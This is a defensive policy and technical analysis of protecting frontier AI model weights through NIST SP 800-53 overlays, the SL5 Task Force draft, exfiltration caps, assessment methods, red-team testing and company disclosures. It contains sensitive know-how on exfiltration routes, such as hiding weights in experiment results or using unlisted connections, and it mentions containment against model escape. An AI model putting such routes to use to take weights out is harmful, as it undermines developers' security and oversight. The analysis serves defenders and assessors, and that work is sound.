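Earlier sections filled gaps in the high baseline one control at a time. Each developer could do the same for its own systems, but they would repeat each other's work, and some might set looser requirements than others. An overlay records these choices once for everyone with a similar system. NIST, MITRE, the Defense Department and an industry group called the SL5 Task Force have all published or begun such guidance for AI. Only the task force wrote its overlay mainly to protect frontier models.

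### How to write an overlay

Overlay authors usually start from a baseline, although NIST also accepts overlays built without one. For a weight store (the central storage that holds a developer's models), they would start with the 370 entries in the high baseline and state which attackers they have in mind, since the baselines don't address insiders or advanced persistent threats.

The next step is to drop controls that don't apply. For example, the overlay could drop CP-9(5), which covers backups at an alternate site, for any developer that has rated availability LOW, provided a risk assessment supports the change.

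The overlay's authors then add controls that the baseline lacks, and NIST encourages them to draw these from the rest of the catalog as far as possible. They also decide which blanks in the controls to fill for everyone and which to leave to each developer. A shared value makes companies easier to compare, but it has to suit all of them.

Guidance explains how a general control applies to a particular system. NIST cautions against changing a control's intent or original wording when adding this detail. The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, reproduces NIST's text word for word and puts additions under separate headings, so readers can see what is new. It also records a reason for each change.

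An overlay's owner can keep it private or submit it to NIST's public repository. NIST reviews each submission against technical criteria and requires a unique name, a version number and a date. If the owner doesn't update the overlay within a year of a new revision of SP 800-53, NIST removes or archives it.

An overlay may appear only as a label in an organization's own rules. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Services Acquisition (SA) Standard* (2023) marks SA-21 (developer screening) with an H for the high baseline. It marks SA-22 (unsupported components) with the labels for all three baselines and the words "Control Overlay".

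### One entry in full

The entry below adds SC-7(10), the control enhancement for preventing exfiltration, to an overlay for a weight store. It uses the earlier example of a 0.5 TB model, a quarter of which (0.125 TB) is useful. The layout loosely follows the template in NIST's January outline.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration |
| In the high baseline | No; this overlay adds it |
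| Applies to | Every store that holds all or part of a model's weights, encrypted or not, from the first checkpoint until the developer destroys the last copy |
| Assumptions | The store and the machines that load from it share one weight enclave; SC-7, SC-7(5), SC-7(21) and AC-4 are in place; the weights are much larger than the enclave's normal output |
| Control text | Unchanged |
| Parameter: frequency of exfiltration tests | "Every three months, and before the enclave reconnects after any change to a boundary device" |
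| Guidance: the cap | Hardware holds all outgoing network traffic, including logs, backups and administration, to a combined 2 KB a second |
| Guidance: copies for other sites | They leave only on encrypted drives, with the approval of two custodians and a senior executive |
| Guidance: tests | Testers use random data, never real weights; in one hour they should get no more than 7.2 MB out through all connections together |
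| Related entries | AC-3(2), MP-5, SI-4(18) |
| Reason | The high baseline permits a 100-gigabit connection that could carry out the whole model in 40 seconds; under the cap, the useful quarter takes about two years |
| Review | Whenever the model's size, compression methods or the expected attackers change |

The 7.2 MB in the test is the cap multiplied by the 3,600 seconds in an hour. If more than that gets out during the test, either the limiter is faulty or a connection bypasses it.

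The 2 KB figure suits this model and this two-year target. An overlay for several companies should give the formula (effective size divided by the shortest acceptable time), and each developer should put its own result in its security plan. The formula will stay correct when models grow or compression improves.

SC-7(10) has only one blank, the frequency of the tests, and neither NIST's January outline nor the SL5 draft fills it. The outline suggests the frequency may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. Its guidance covers attackers who learn about a model or its training data by using the application, but doesn't mention weights. The SL5 draft also sets no rate for its cap, so a developer that adopted either entry would still have to make the hardest decisions itself.

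### NIST's unfinished series

In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The paper proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) in October 2026, after the executive order that changed how agencies refer to AI. It left its earlier documents unaltered, so both names remain in use for the same project.

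The outline of January 2026 divides the series into five reports:

| Report | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method | Part of the January outline |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Part of the January outline |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | No draft listed |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | No draft listed |
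| NISTIR 8605D | Using single and multiple AI agents | No draft listed |

NIST planned to issue public drafts of the first two by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. In early December, the project page still listed only the outline, so NIST appears to have missed that target. It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The developer overlay, NISTIR 8605C, matters most for weights. NIST names model weights among the components the series will cover, and a developer holds them in more places than a customer does. But NIST hasn't released the overlay, so a developer that needs to protect weights now can't plan around it.

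The overlay for AI developers would draw mainly on an existing document, SP 800-218A, which is NIST's guide to secure software development for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. It identifies the products of model development that are critical for security and gives good practices for securing them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes mapping those products and practices to the controls in SP 800-53. The overlay would also draw on a draft guide to managing the misuse of such models. SP 800-218A helps a developer decide what to protect, and SP 800-53 supplies numbered requirements that an outsider can check. Until NIST publishes the mapping, each developer has to connect the two itself.

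### SAFE-AI and the Defense Department's guide

MITRE's SAFE-AI works from threats to controls and maps them to ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems. About half of the report's first 66 pages are questions and answers for assessment interviews, so it serves assessors at least as much as engineers. It also includes an overlay for High Value Assets, the government's term for its most critical information and systems.

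SAFE-AI gives weights no special treatment. A weight store under the high baseline should already have most of the controls that SAFE-AI recommends against exposure of a model. The paper is more useful for finding threats that a general security plan has left out than for deciding how strongly to protect weights.

The Defense Department's 2025 tailoring guide adapts the department's existing risk management process to AI. It is for defense programs, and for private developers mainly when they build or run systems for the department. It covers the security of AI systems generally, with weights as one asset among several. A defense program that holds weights gets much of its protection from the separate CNSS baselines.

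### The SL5 Task Force's standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has a core team and about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, among others, but note that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document.

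The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to do so within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, influencing chip designs and vetting staff.

Its threat model is far more demanding than anything NIST assumed for the high baseline. The attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using a state's infrastructure. They may want the weights, the research and software needed to build a similar model, or the model's outputs. They may also tamper with the model's inputs.

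Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete overlay on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 (IL6), the level for cloud services that handle classified information up to Secret. IL6 is separate from NIST's scale of low, moderate and high. It incorporates both the CNSS baselines and FedRAMP High, so it goes beyond NIST's high baseline. The mapping from IL6 to SL5 is not yet available.

### Distance from the high baseline

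The draft has 43 entries in ten families. Checking each against SP 800-53B, whose selections are the same for release 5.2.0, gives the following count:

| Family | Entries | In the high baseline | Outside it | Which ones are outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | 1 | 3 | AC-3(2), AC-4(9), AC-4(15) |
| Configuration management | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
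| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | 0 | 3 | PE-2(3), PE-3(8), PE-19(1) |
| Program management | 1 | 0 | 1 | PM-12 |
| Personnel security | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | 4 | 1 | SA-20 |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | 5 | 4 | SR-3(1), SR-3(3), SR-5(2), SR-13 |
| System and communications protection | 11 | 4 | 7 | SC-7(10), SC-8(5), SC-15(3), SC-28(3), SC-29, SC-32, SC-49 |
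| System and information integrity | 5 | 2 | 3 | SI-3(10), SI-7(9), SI-7(10) |
| Total | 43 | 21 | 22 | |

Of the 43 entries, 22 are outside the high baseline. Sixteen are enhancements, and all of them except PE-19(1) strengthen a control that the baseline already includes. Adding all 22 would expand the baseline by about 6 percent, from 370 entries to 392.

That makes the distance look smaller than it is. One new entry, PE-19(1), means shielding whole rooms, and another, SC-49, depends on features that chip makers have to design in. Many of the 21 shared entries become stricter. IA-3, for example, requires attestation in the SL5 draft. The count also excludes the draft's rules for constructing secure buildings, because they have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53.

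Starting from IL6 should require fewer additions, since the CNSS baselines already cover some of the 22, including SC-7(10). The number of additions will probably grow for either starting point when the task force adds measures that developers can put in place quickly.

### How the four compare

| | Audience | Impact level assumed | Is weight theft the main concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's COSIS series | Organizations that use AI, with one volume planned for developers | Moderate | No, though the developer volume could change that |
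| MITRE's SAFE-AI | Teams that choose and assess controls for AI systems | No single level; includes an overlay for High Value Assets | No |
| Defense Department guide | Defense programs | Set for each system under CNSS's rules | No |
| SL5 draft | Frontier AI developers | Beyond high, with IL6 as the planned base | Yes, alongside sabotage and theft of research |

NIST's January outline and the SL5 draft have different purposes, and their controls barely overlap. The outline lists 59 entries, including those it only proposes, and just four are also in the SL5 draft: SC-7(10), SC-32 (system partitioning), SI-3 (malicious code protection) and SR-11 (component authenticity). Eight of the 59 concern personal information, so they suit software that screens résumés but do little to protect stored weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because the outline is incomplete and is written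 for systems that already have the moderate baseline in place. Even so, a frontier developer that followed the outline would be preparing for a problem other than protecting its weights.

A developer that wants to protect weights should start from the SL5 draft's 22 additions, even if it isn't aiming for SL5. It can use SAFE-AI to look for threats it has missed, and use NIST's developer overlay once NIST publishes it.

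### Is an overlay the right form?

Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because high-security organizations already use SP 800-53 and have long experience with it, because those organizations can easily adopt additions to it, and because an overlay shows only what is new. Most of the additions strengthen controls that a developer at the high baseline already has, which supports the last reason. The first reason is weaker for AI, because that experience comes mostly from systems that held no file worth a billion-dollar operation to steal.

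A drawback of overlays is their length. The draft takes 29 pages to cover 43 entries, partly because it reprints NIST's text. At that rate, a complete overlay of 392 entries would run to about 260 pages. Leaving out the reprinted text would shorten it, but readers would have to consult more documents at once. This is already a problem because ten of the 43 entries consist mainly of an instruction to apply SP 800-161, and the rules on staff depend on a separate document that defines the sensitivity levels.

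Overlays also change slowly. NIST's series will take about two years from concept paper to final version if it stays on schedule, and a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period. References go out of date too. The SL5 draft cites the 2014 edition of the CNSS instruction, which CNSS replaced in 2022. Using formulas instead of fixed numbers, as with the cap on outgoing data, helps keep an overlay current, but it can't help with an attack that nobody had thought of when the overlay was written.

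The most serious objection is that the overlay could create false comfort. A company that met all 43 entries could say that it follows the SL5 standard, even though Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 needs many other controls. They also have the developer's own security chief or site security manager certify its secure buildings, and they list whether this gives meaningful assurance as an open question.

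One remedy is to define the result the controls should achieve together before choosing them. NIST suggests this approach and calls the result a capability. For a weight store, the capability might be "no one can remove a useful part of the weights in less than two years". An overlay organized this way would make it obvious that SC-7(10) fails if someone can walk out with a drive.

The draft also lets each developer set the capability threshold above which a model is covered. A developer could set the threshold just above its most capable current model and truthfully report that it follows the draft for every covered model, because none of its current models would be covered. A later version could prevent this by specifying which test results make a model covered.

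## Testing whether the controls work

Someone has to check whether a developer's machines and staff actually follow its overlay or security plan. The assessment, authorization and monitoring (CA) family covers this work, and the high baseline includes 14 of its controls and enhancements as of release 5.2.0. NIST leaves nearly every frequency in the family for the developer to set, so a company could inspect its weight store once every five years and still comply.

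### From a control to a finding

The current revision of SP 800-53A, the guide for assessors (NIST, 2022), breaks each control into determination statements, which the assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". *AC*, a third-party page that reproduces the access control procedures, lists 26 statements for AC-2 (account management) and one for AC-3 (access enforcement). A file store that lets anyone open any file could therefore satisfy 26 of these 27 statements, or 96 percent. An outsider should ask which statements failed rather than rely on the percentage.

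*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, an online summary of the guide, describes three assessment methods: examining documents, settings and activities; interviewing staff; and testing a mechanism by running it and comparing the actual result with the expected one. Assessors don't have to use all three on everything, but they must justify their choice. They also set the depth of the work (how closely to look) and its coverage (how many things to look at) at basic, focused or comprehensive.

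AC-2(3), which requires the system to disable certain accounts, makes a good example. Suppose the developer has filled its blanks with "one hour" for disabling an account and "14 days" for inactivity. The enhancement has four statements:

| The system disables an account within an hour when it | Evidence to accept | Evidence to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Has expired | The assessor creates an account that expires at noon, and at 1 p.m. neither the store nor the key server accepts it | A policy that sets expiry dates |
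| No longer has an owner | The assessor compares a full list of live accounts with the lists of departed staff and finished jobs | A few disabled accounts that an administrator picked out |
| Violates policy | The assessor plants a forbidden shared account, and the system disables it in time | An administrator's assurance that none exist |
| Has been inactive for 14 days | Last-use times for every account, including service accounts | A screenshot of the setting |

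Interviews often show where to test. An engineer might mention that when a training run ends, the scheduler closes the job, but someone has to file a ticket to close the run's account. The assessor then tries the account of a run that finished nine days ago. The store denies access, but the key server still releases a data key. The assessor marks the second statement "other than satisfied" and records which part failed and how a thief could exploit the failure. After the developer fixes the fault, the assessor repeats the test.

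Complete paperwork can hide a control that doesn't work. An interviewee in Help Net Security's *Spotless compliance evidence can still hide a broken control* describes access reviews that both the policy and the compliance software recorded as done, although nobody had judged who needed access. The auditor usually discovers this, often by asking about the review itself. To test this control for model weights, an assessor could add an unnecessary permission to a dummy weight store shortly before the next review required by AC-6(7) and see whether the reviewer removes it.

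### Independent assessors

CA-2 requires control assessments at every baseline level, and CA-2(1), in the moderate and high baselines, requires independent assessors, meaning impartial ones. NIST bars assessors from judging their own work or acting as managers of the organization they assess, but it accepts assessors from elsewhere in the same organization. An internal audit team can qualify if it has no part in building or running the weight store. This arrangement is enough to catch mistakes, but it offers weaker protection against pressure from executives who want to release a model quickly.

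CA-2(2), which is only in the high baseline, requires specialized assessments. The organization chooses them from a list that includes malicious user testing, insider threat assessment and "data leakage or data loss assessment", and decides whether to announce them. A developer can use CA-2(2) to require exfiltration tests without waiting for an overlay to add SC-7(10). However, it can instead choose "performance and load testing", which doesn't test whether the weights are protected from theft.

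### What a sample of 300 hosts can show

Assessors rarely have time to inspect every machine by hand. Suppose 1 percent of the cluster's 12,500 hosts, or 125, deviate from the approved configuration. As with the accelerators tested on delivery, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that deviates. Sampling is therefore a good way to find widespread carelessness, such as a patch that failed on one rack in a hundred. If the sample contains no deviations, the assessor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of hosts deviate, but that could still be more than a hundred hosts.

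A thief may need to change only one host. The chance that the sample includes it is

300 ÷ 12,500 = 2.4 percent

Drawing a fresh sample every month for a year raises the chance of finding the change to about 25 percent, provided the thief leaves it in place. To reach 95 percent in one round, the assessor would have to check 11,875 hosts. Even then the check might miss the change, because a thief with full control of a host can make it report the approved settings.

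Software can check all 12,500 hosts instead of a sample, but a compromised host can report false results. To detect this, the developer needs attestation from hardware that the intruder can't alter. People can then concentrate on the machines that matter most. Under SP 800-53A, comprehensive coverage combines a large sample with specific objects that the assessor considers particularly important. For a weight store, those are the key servers, log servers, boundary devices and approval system. The assessor should inspect all of them and choose the random sample personally, since an administrator may steer the choice toward well-maintained machines.

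### Attacking the store on purpose

Penetration testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. CA-8 requires such tests, and CA-8(1) requires an independent team to run them. Only the high baseline includes either control. The organization chooses which systems to test and how often, so a company could have testers attack its public website every year without ever testing the weight store.

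SP 800-53A calls for defining the test's environment, attack surface, type of attacker, objective, level of effort and rules. A developer might write: "Two weeks, four testers, starting from one researcher's laptop; the objective is to move 1 GB of the dummy model outside the company; no real weights and no interference with training." This test takes eight person-weeks, while the attacker in the SL5 draft has the equivalent of 1,000 people, or about 50,000 person-weeks a year. If the testers succeed, a modest attacker could too, but a failure shows only that eight person-weeks weren't enough for that team.

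The high baseline omits red team exercises, CA-8(2), which test the defenders' response as well as the system and may include tricking staff by telephone or email. It also omits CA-8(3), which tests a building's physical defenses. A developer should add CA-8(3) if its drives are worth stealing.

RAND recommends both automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate the weights, and red teams that start with employee credentials. Starting with credentials saves the testers weeks of phishing and is realistic, because a bribed employee would have them too. The developer should repeat the exercise with the accounts of a researcher, an on-call engineer, a machine administrator and an AI agent.

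For known routes, a program can try every day to send random data through each outgoing connection, including those for logs and backups, to check that the cap holds. Testers can look manually for routes that nobody has listed. They might hide the dummy model in experiment results or pack it into a "loss", as in the earlier example.

The most useful results are how much data got out and how long the defenders took to notice. Suppose the cap is 2 KB a second and staff notice after three days:

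2 KB × 259,200 seconds = 518 MB

That is 0.4 percent of the useful quarter (125 GB) of the 0.5 TB model. If the testers find a forgotten connection that carries one gigabit a second, an attacker could take the whole useful quarter through it in under 17 minutes, so detection after three days would be too late. A developer that tests detection and the cap separately could pass both tests and still miss that connection.

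### Known weaknesses and permission to operate

Some weaknesses found in testing can't be fixed the same day. CA-5 requires a plan of action and milestones, a list of known weaknesses and their planned repairs. For the orphaned account above, a developer might write: "Key server accepts accounts of finished runs. Owner: head of key management. Until fixed, staff close these accounts by hand every hour. Due in seven days." NIST doesn't set a maximum time for a repair, so a developer can keep moving its due dates. It should record every postponement. Putting off the repair of a serious weakness month after month for a year amounts to accepting the risk, and someone senior should have to make that decision openly.

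Under CA-6, that person is a senior official, who must authorize the system before it starts operating and in doing so accepts the remaining risk to the organization, to individuals, to other organizations and to "the Nation". In government this official has to be a federal employee. A private company can appoint one of its executives, who then accepts a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. At the least, the official shouldn't be the person responsible for releasing models on time. CA-6(2), which no baseline includes, adds a second official from another organization and would suit a developer whose weights are in a rented data center.

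An authorization for a weight store should name the models it covers and the events that end it. These events might include a failed exfiltration test, a new site, or a model that shows more dangerous abilities in evaluations than the last one did.

### How often to test a cluster that changes daily

An assessment describes the system on the day of the assessment. Suppose each host has a 1 percent chance of changing on any given day. The share that hasn't changed after 90 days is

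0.99⁹⁰ = 40 percent

and after a year it is under 3 percent. An annual report on such a cluster mostly describes machines that no longer exist in that form.

CA-7, in all three baselines, therefore requires continuous monitoring. The organization chooses what to measure and how often, assesses its controls on that schedule, and responds to the results. CA-7(1), in the moderate and high baselines, requires independent assessors for this work as well. "Continuous" is looser than it sounds, since NIST means often enough to support decisions about risk. NIST's separate guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, advises checking controls more often if they change frequently or perform critical functions. These values would follow that advice for a weight store:

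| Activity | Control | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every host with its approved configuration | CA-7 | Daily, and before the key server releases a key to the host |
| Automated exfiltration attempts | CA-2(2) | Daily, and after any change to a boundary device |
| Manual attempts with employee credentials | CA-2(2), CA-8(2) | Every three months |
| Independent penetration test | CA-8, CA-8(1) | Every six months, and before a new weight enclave opens |
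| Assessment of all controls | CA-2, CA-2(1) | A quarter of them every three months |
| Update of known weaknesses | CA-5 | Weekly, with new findings added the same day |
| Renewal of the authorization | CA-6 | Yearly, or sooner if a listed event occurs |

The interval between tests limits how long a fault in a control can go undetected. If faults appear at random times, an annual test finds them after six months on average and a daily test after 12 hours.

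People can't keep up that pace with spreadsheets. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a web page last updated in September 2026, describes automated "defect checks", which compare a system's desired state with its actual state. For AC-2(3), a program would read the one-hour limit from the security plan, read the accounts from the store, and report any that had lasted longer than the limit.

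The program can do this only if the plan is in a format it can read, such as the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). NIST publishes its assessment procedures in OSCAL, which also has formats for security plans, test results and lists of weaknesses. An assessor could use it to find every blank that a developer had left empty or changed since the last visit. An outsider with access to two companies' plans could compare their values for SC-28 in seconds. But a plan written in OSCAL can still be wrong. If it omits a researcher's copy of the weights, the software will miss that copy and report that every listed copy is encrypted.

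### A breach of an assessed provider

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China broke into Microsoft cloud email accounts at 22 organizations, including the accounts of senior US officials. Federal agencies used that cloud under FedRAMP, which requires an independent assessment. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

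The intruders had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and had left this one active. A separate flaw let the key work for business accounts too. Microsoft couldn't determine how the intruders got it. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written, which relied on logs that Microsoft sold at extra cost. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

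This case closely resembles the theft of model weights because a single small key gave access to a great deal of data, and the owner learned of the theft from a customer. A thief who runs stolen weights in private has no customers who could report the theft.

An assessor could have caught the old key by listing every active signing key by age, which takes an afternoon. But SC-12 lets an organization write its own key management requirements, so a provider with no age limit for keys might have passed. The token flaw was a mistake in the software's design, which an assessor working through the catalog statement by statement is unlikely to find, though a penetration tester might.

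The case therefore counts against treating a passed assessment as proof of security, but not against assessment itself. Most of RAND's 38 routes to the weights are ordinary, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and routine checks are good at closing those. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found more frequent gaps in the adoption of security measures where a regime's verification or another basic element was weak. This supports the case for assessment, although a measure that has been adopted may still fail to stop a thief. The developer should treat a passed assessment as the minimum and use the exfiltration tests to judge its defense against capable attackers.

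### Who could assess a private laboratory

NIST has no authority to send assessors into a private company. Mitch and colleagues compare four arrangements that could fill the gap:

| Arrangement | Verification | Penalties | Security they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a new federal body | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | Graduated penalties, up to suspension of operations | High |
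| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Third-party audits and regular vulnerability scans | Loss of the authorization | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Third-party audits and regular vulnerability scans | Loss of the certificate, made public | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal scheme | None | Low |

The last column is a judgment about schemes that don't yet exist, based on the case studies and interviews. The reasoning is convincing for weights. Only the first arrangement includes government penetration tests, and Mitch and colleagues consider it the most capable of defending against states. It would also cost the industry the most. The second would cover only developers that want federal customers, and might miss the training cluster if the assessed system includes only the serving machines. Even under self-regulation, the government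 could open its penetration testing programs to AI developers, which seems worth doing whichever arrangement is adopted.

Illinois has gone further than the federal government. Its July 2026 law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Annual audits are too infrequent for a cluster that changes daily, unless the auditors also examine the records of the daily checks and repeat some of those checks.

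Until then, developers largely certify themselves. Thiergart and colleagues rightly leave open whether it means much for a developer's own security officer to certify its secure buildings. That officer may have chosen the site, defended its budget and promised the executives an opening date. NIST's own standard of impartiality would disqualify such an officer as an assessor.

Outside assessors create a risk because their notes describe weaknesses in the system where the weights are stored, and a state that can't break into the developer's lab may try the assessors' office instead. The developer can reduce this risk by screening assessors as it screens staff with the same access, and by keeping their working papers on its premises. It shouldn't refuse outside assessors on grounds of secrecy, because they can test almost everything with random data in place of the weights and never need a copy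 of the model.

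## Using the catalog to rate AI companies

Investors, customers and lawmakers usually can't test a developer's controls, so they must judge how well it protects its model weights from what it publishes. Federal standards give them a shared vocabulary, and several groups have mapped those standards to scales or guidelines for AI developers.

### Where three groups place the high baseline

RAND attaches a federal standard to each of its top three levels:

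| Level | Standard | Who normally follows it | What RAND leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | SP 800-171, and later Level 3 of the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information | CMMC's compliance assessment |
| SL4 | Controls commensurate with FedRAMP High | Cloud services that agencies use | FedRAMP certification |
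| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information | Holders of the most closely restricted intelligence | Government accreditation |

RAND wants the security measures themselves rather than certification. It also cautions that its levels aren't a standard and should be used only to relate security measures to security outcomes.

NIST derived SP 800-171 from its moderate baseline, and FedRAMP High builds on the high baseline, so the high baseline belongs at about SL4 on this scale. A company without these federal controls is probably below SL4, but one that has them may still be far from it. RAND's overview of SL4 lists 41 measures on top of those from lower levels, and matching FedRAMP High is only one of them. Another is four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two such layers and SL5 requires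 eight, while the high baseline sets no number.

Barrett and colleagues include the high baseline in their general guidelines for protecting proprietary weights. Their profile also lists high-priority steps, such as red-teaming and setting limits on acceptable risk, that they treat as minimum expectations. Weight protection is under a separate heading and isn't on that list, so a developer could meet those expectations without using the baseline. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats government baselines as a minimum and adds to them.

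The three differ because they have different aims. RAND starts with a class of attacker and works out what would stop it. Barrett and colleagues cover many kinds of harm from AI, so it makes sense for them to point to an existing standard for protecting weights. Thiergart and colleagues plan for attacks by the most capable states, which the high baseline is plainly too weak to stop. An outsider should therefore ask which attackers a company has in mind when it says it follows federal standards.

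### Yardsticks in government rules

The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on AI exports, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered advanced chips and the weights of the most capable unpublished models. Data center operators that wanted a general authorization to receive chips had to meet security conditions, including cybersecurity at the level of FedRAMP High, which is based on the high baseline. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

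Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing schemes such as CMMC. It would apply to developers through their defense contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the department could ignore it. The act also lets the department choose which controls to require, so it doesn't give a rater a baseline to apply.

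California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage detail, because a company that promises "appropriate security" runs less risk of a fine than one that promises to test its output cap every three months.

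### What companies disclose

Developers' frameworks vary in how precisely they describe security. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended a RAND level for several dangerous capabilities, so outsiders have a specific target to ask about. OpenAI's April 2025 framework described kinds of controls, such as access management and independent security audits. Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed NIST 800-53 among the guidance to follow "where appropriate", but didn't specify a baseline. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so a rater has to record which version a promise comes from.

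Companies also advertise certificates, most often for ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a company's controls). Either may leave out the training cluster, so a rater has to check what each one covers.

Anthropic's risk reports go slightly further. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers model weight security in less than a page, within an appendix on monitoring and blocking misbehavior by the company's own models. An earlier report has up to two pages on the subject, including a list of notable controls, and a separate appendix that Anthropic redacted. Another has about a page on weight security.

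*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review of the August report's chapter that contains the appendix. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the report's argument held together, but they couldn't check whether the key server refuses an unapproved job.

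### A delay to improve weight security

In November 2026, Anthropic gave a rare public sign of how it judges its own weight security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the new model's weights and its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

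News reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls the decision a training delay, which matches the announcement. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents it as a pause in releasing the latest model. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models, but to improve its filters against misuse, which do not stop anyone from copying the weights. CyberScoop adds that Amodei may extend the six-week delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

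A costly delay is better evidence than a sentence in a policy that a company takes weight security seriously. By delaying, Anthropic also admitted that its protection in November fell short of what it wanted for the next model. But the announcement doesn't specify a security level, control or test. If training starts in January, outsiders won't know what improved unless Anthropic tells them.

### What the scorecards measure

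The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of these grades measures weight security. The institute says it can't assess companies' cybersecurity investments to protect weights because companies rarely disclose them. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

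Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 percent. Weight security counts toward the score as part of the "containment measures" against a model's theft or escape. These measures are one component of risk treatment, a category in which the median score was 21 percent.

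Those scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they wrote, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company with excellent security and a vague framework would score badly. Governance scores are more directly useful for judging security because they show who inside the company could challenge a bad decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

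| Source | Does it cover weight security? | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Yes | A target level for some capabilities |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Yes | Kinds of controls |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Yes, briefly | Some of the measures in use |
| Anthropic's delay | Yes | That the company wanted better security |
| ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Only if the scope includes systems with weights | That an auditor checked something |
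| AI Safety Index | No | How companies compare on other safety practices |
| Stelling and colleagues | Yes, as written promises | How specific the promises are |

### A method for an outside rater

A rater can use the catalog's families as a checklist, even when a company never mentions NIST.

1. Choose a system and a date, such as "every machine that holds weights of the company's best model, on 1 December".
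2. List the 18 families in the high baseline, then add the omitted entries that matter most for weights: AC-3(2), SC-7(10), SC-28(3) and PM-12.
3. Find the best evidence for each, and mark it public, asserted or absent.
4. Write down the most important missing value, such as the rate of an output cap, and ask the company for it.
5. Publish the marks and the unanswered questions without averaging them.

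Evidence is public if an outsider can examine it without relying on the company's word. An independent assessor's published finding would qualify, as would a document that the control requires. Evidence is asserted if the company says it does something but offers no way to check. Evidence is absent if the rater found neither kind, though the company may still have the control.

The ban on averages is needed because a company could have a high average and still have a gap that lets a thief steal the weights. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another.

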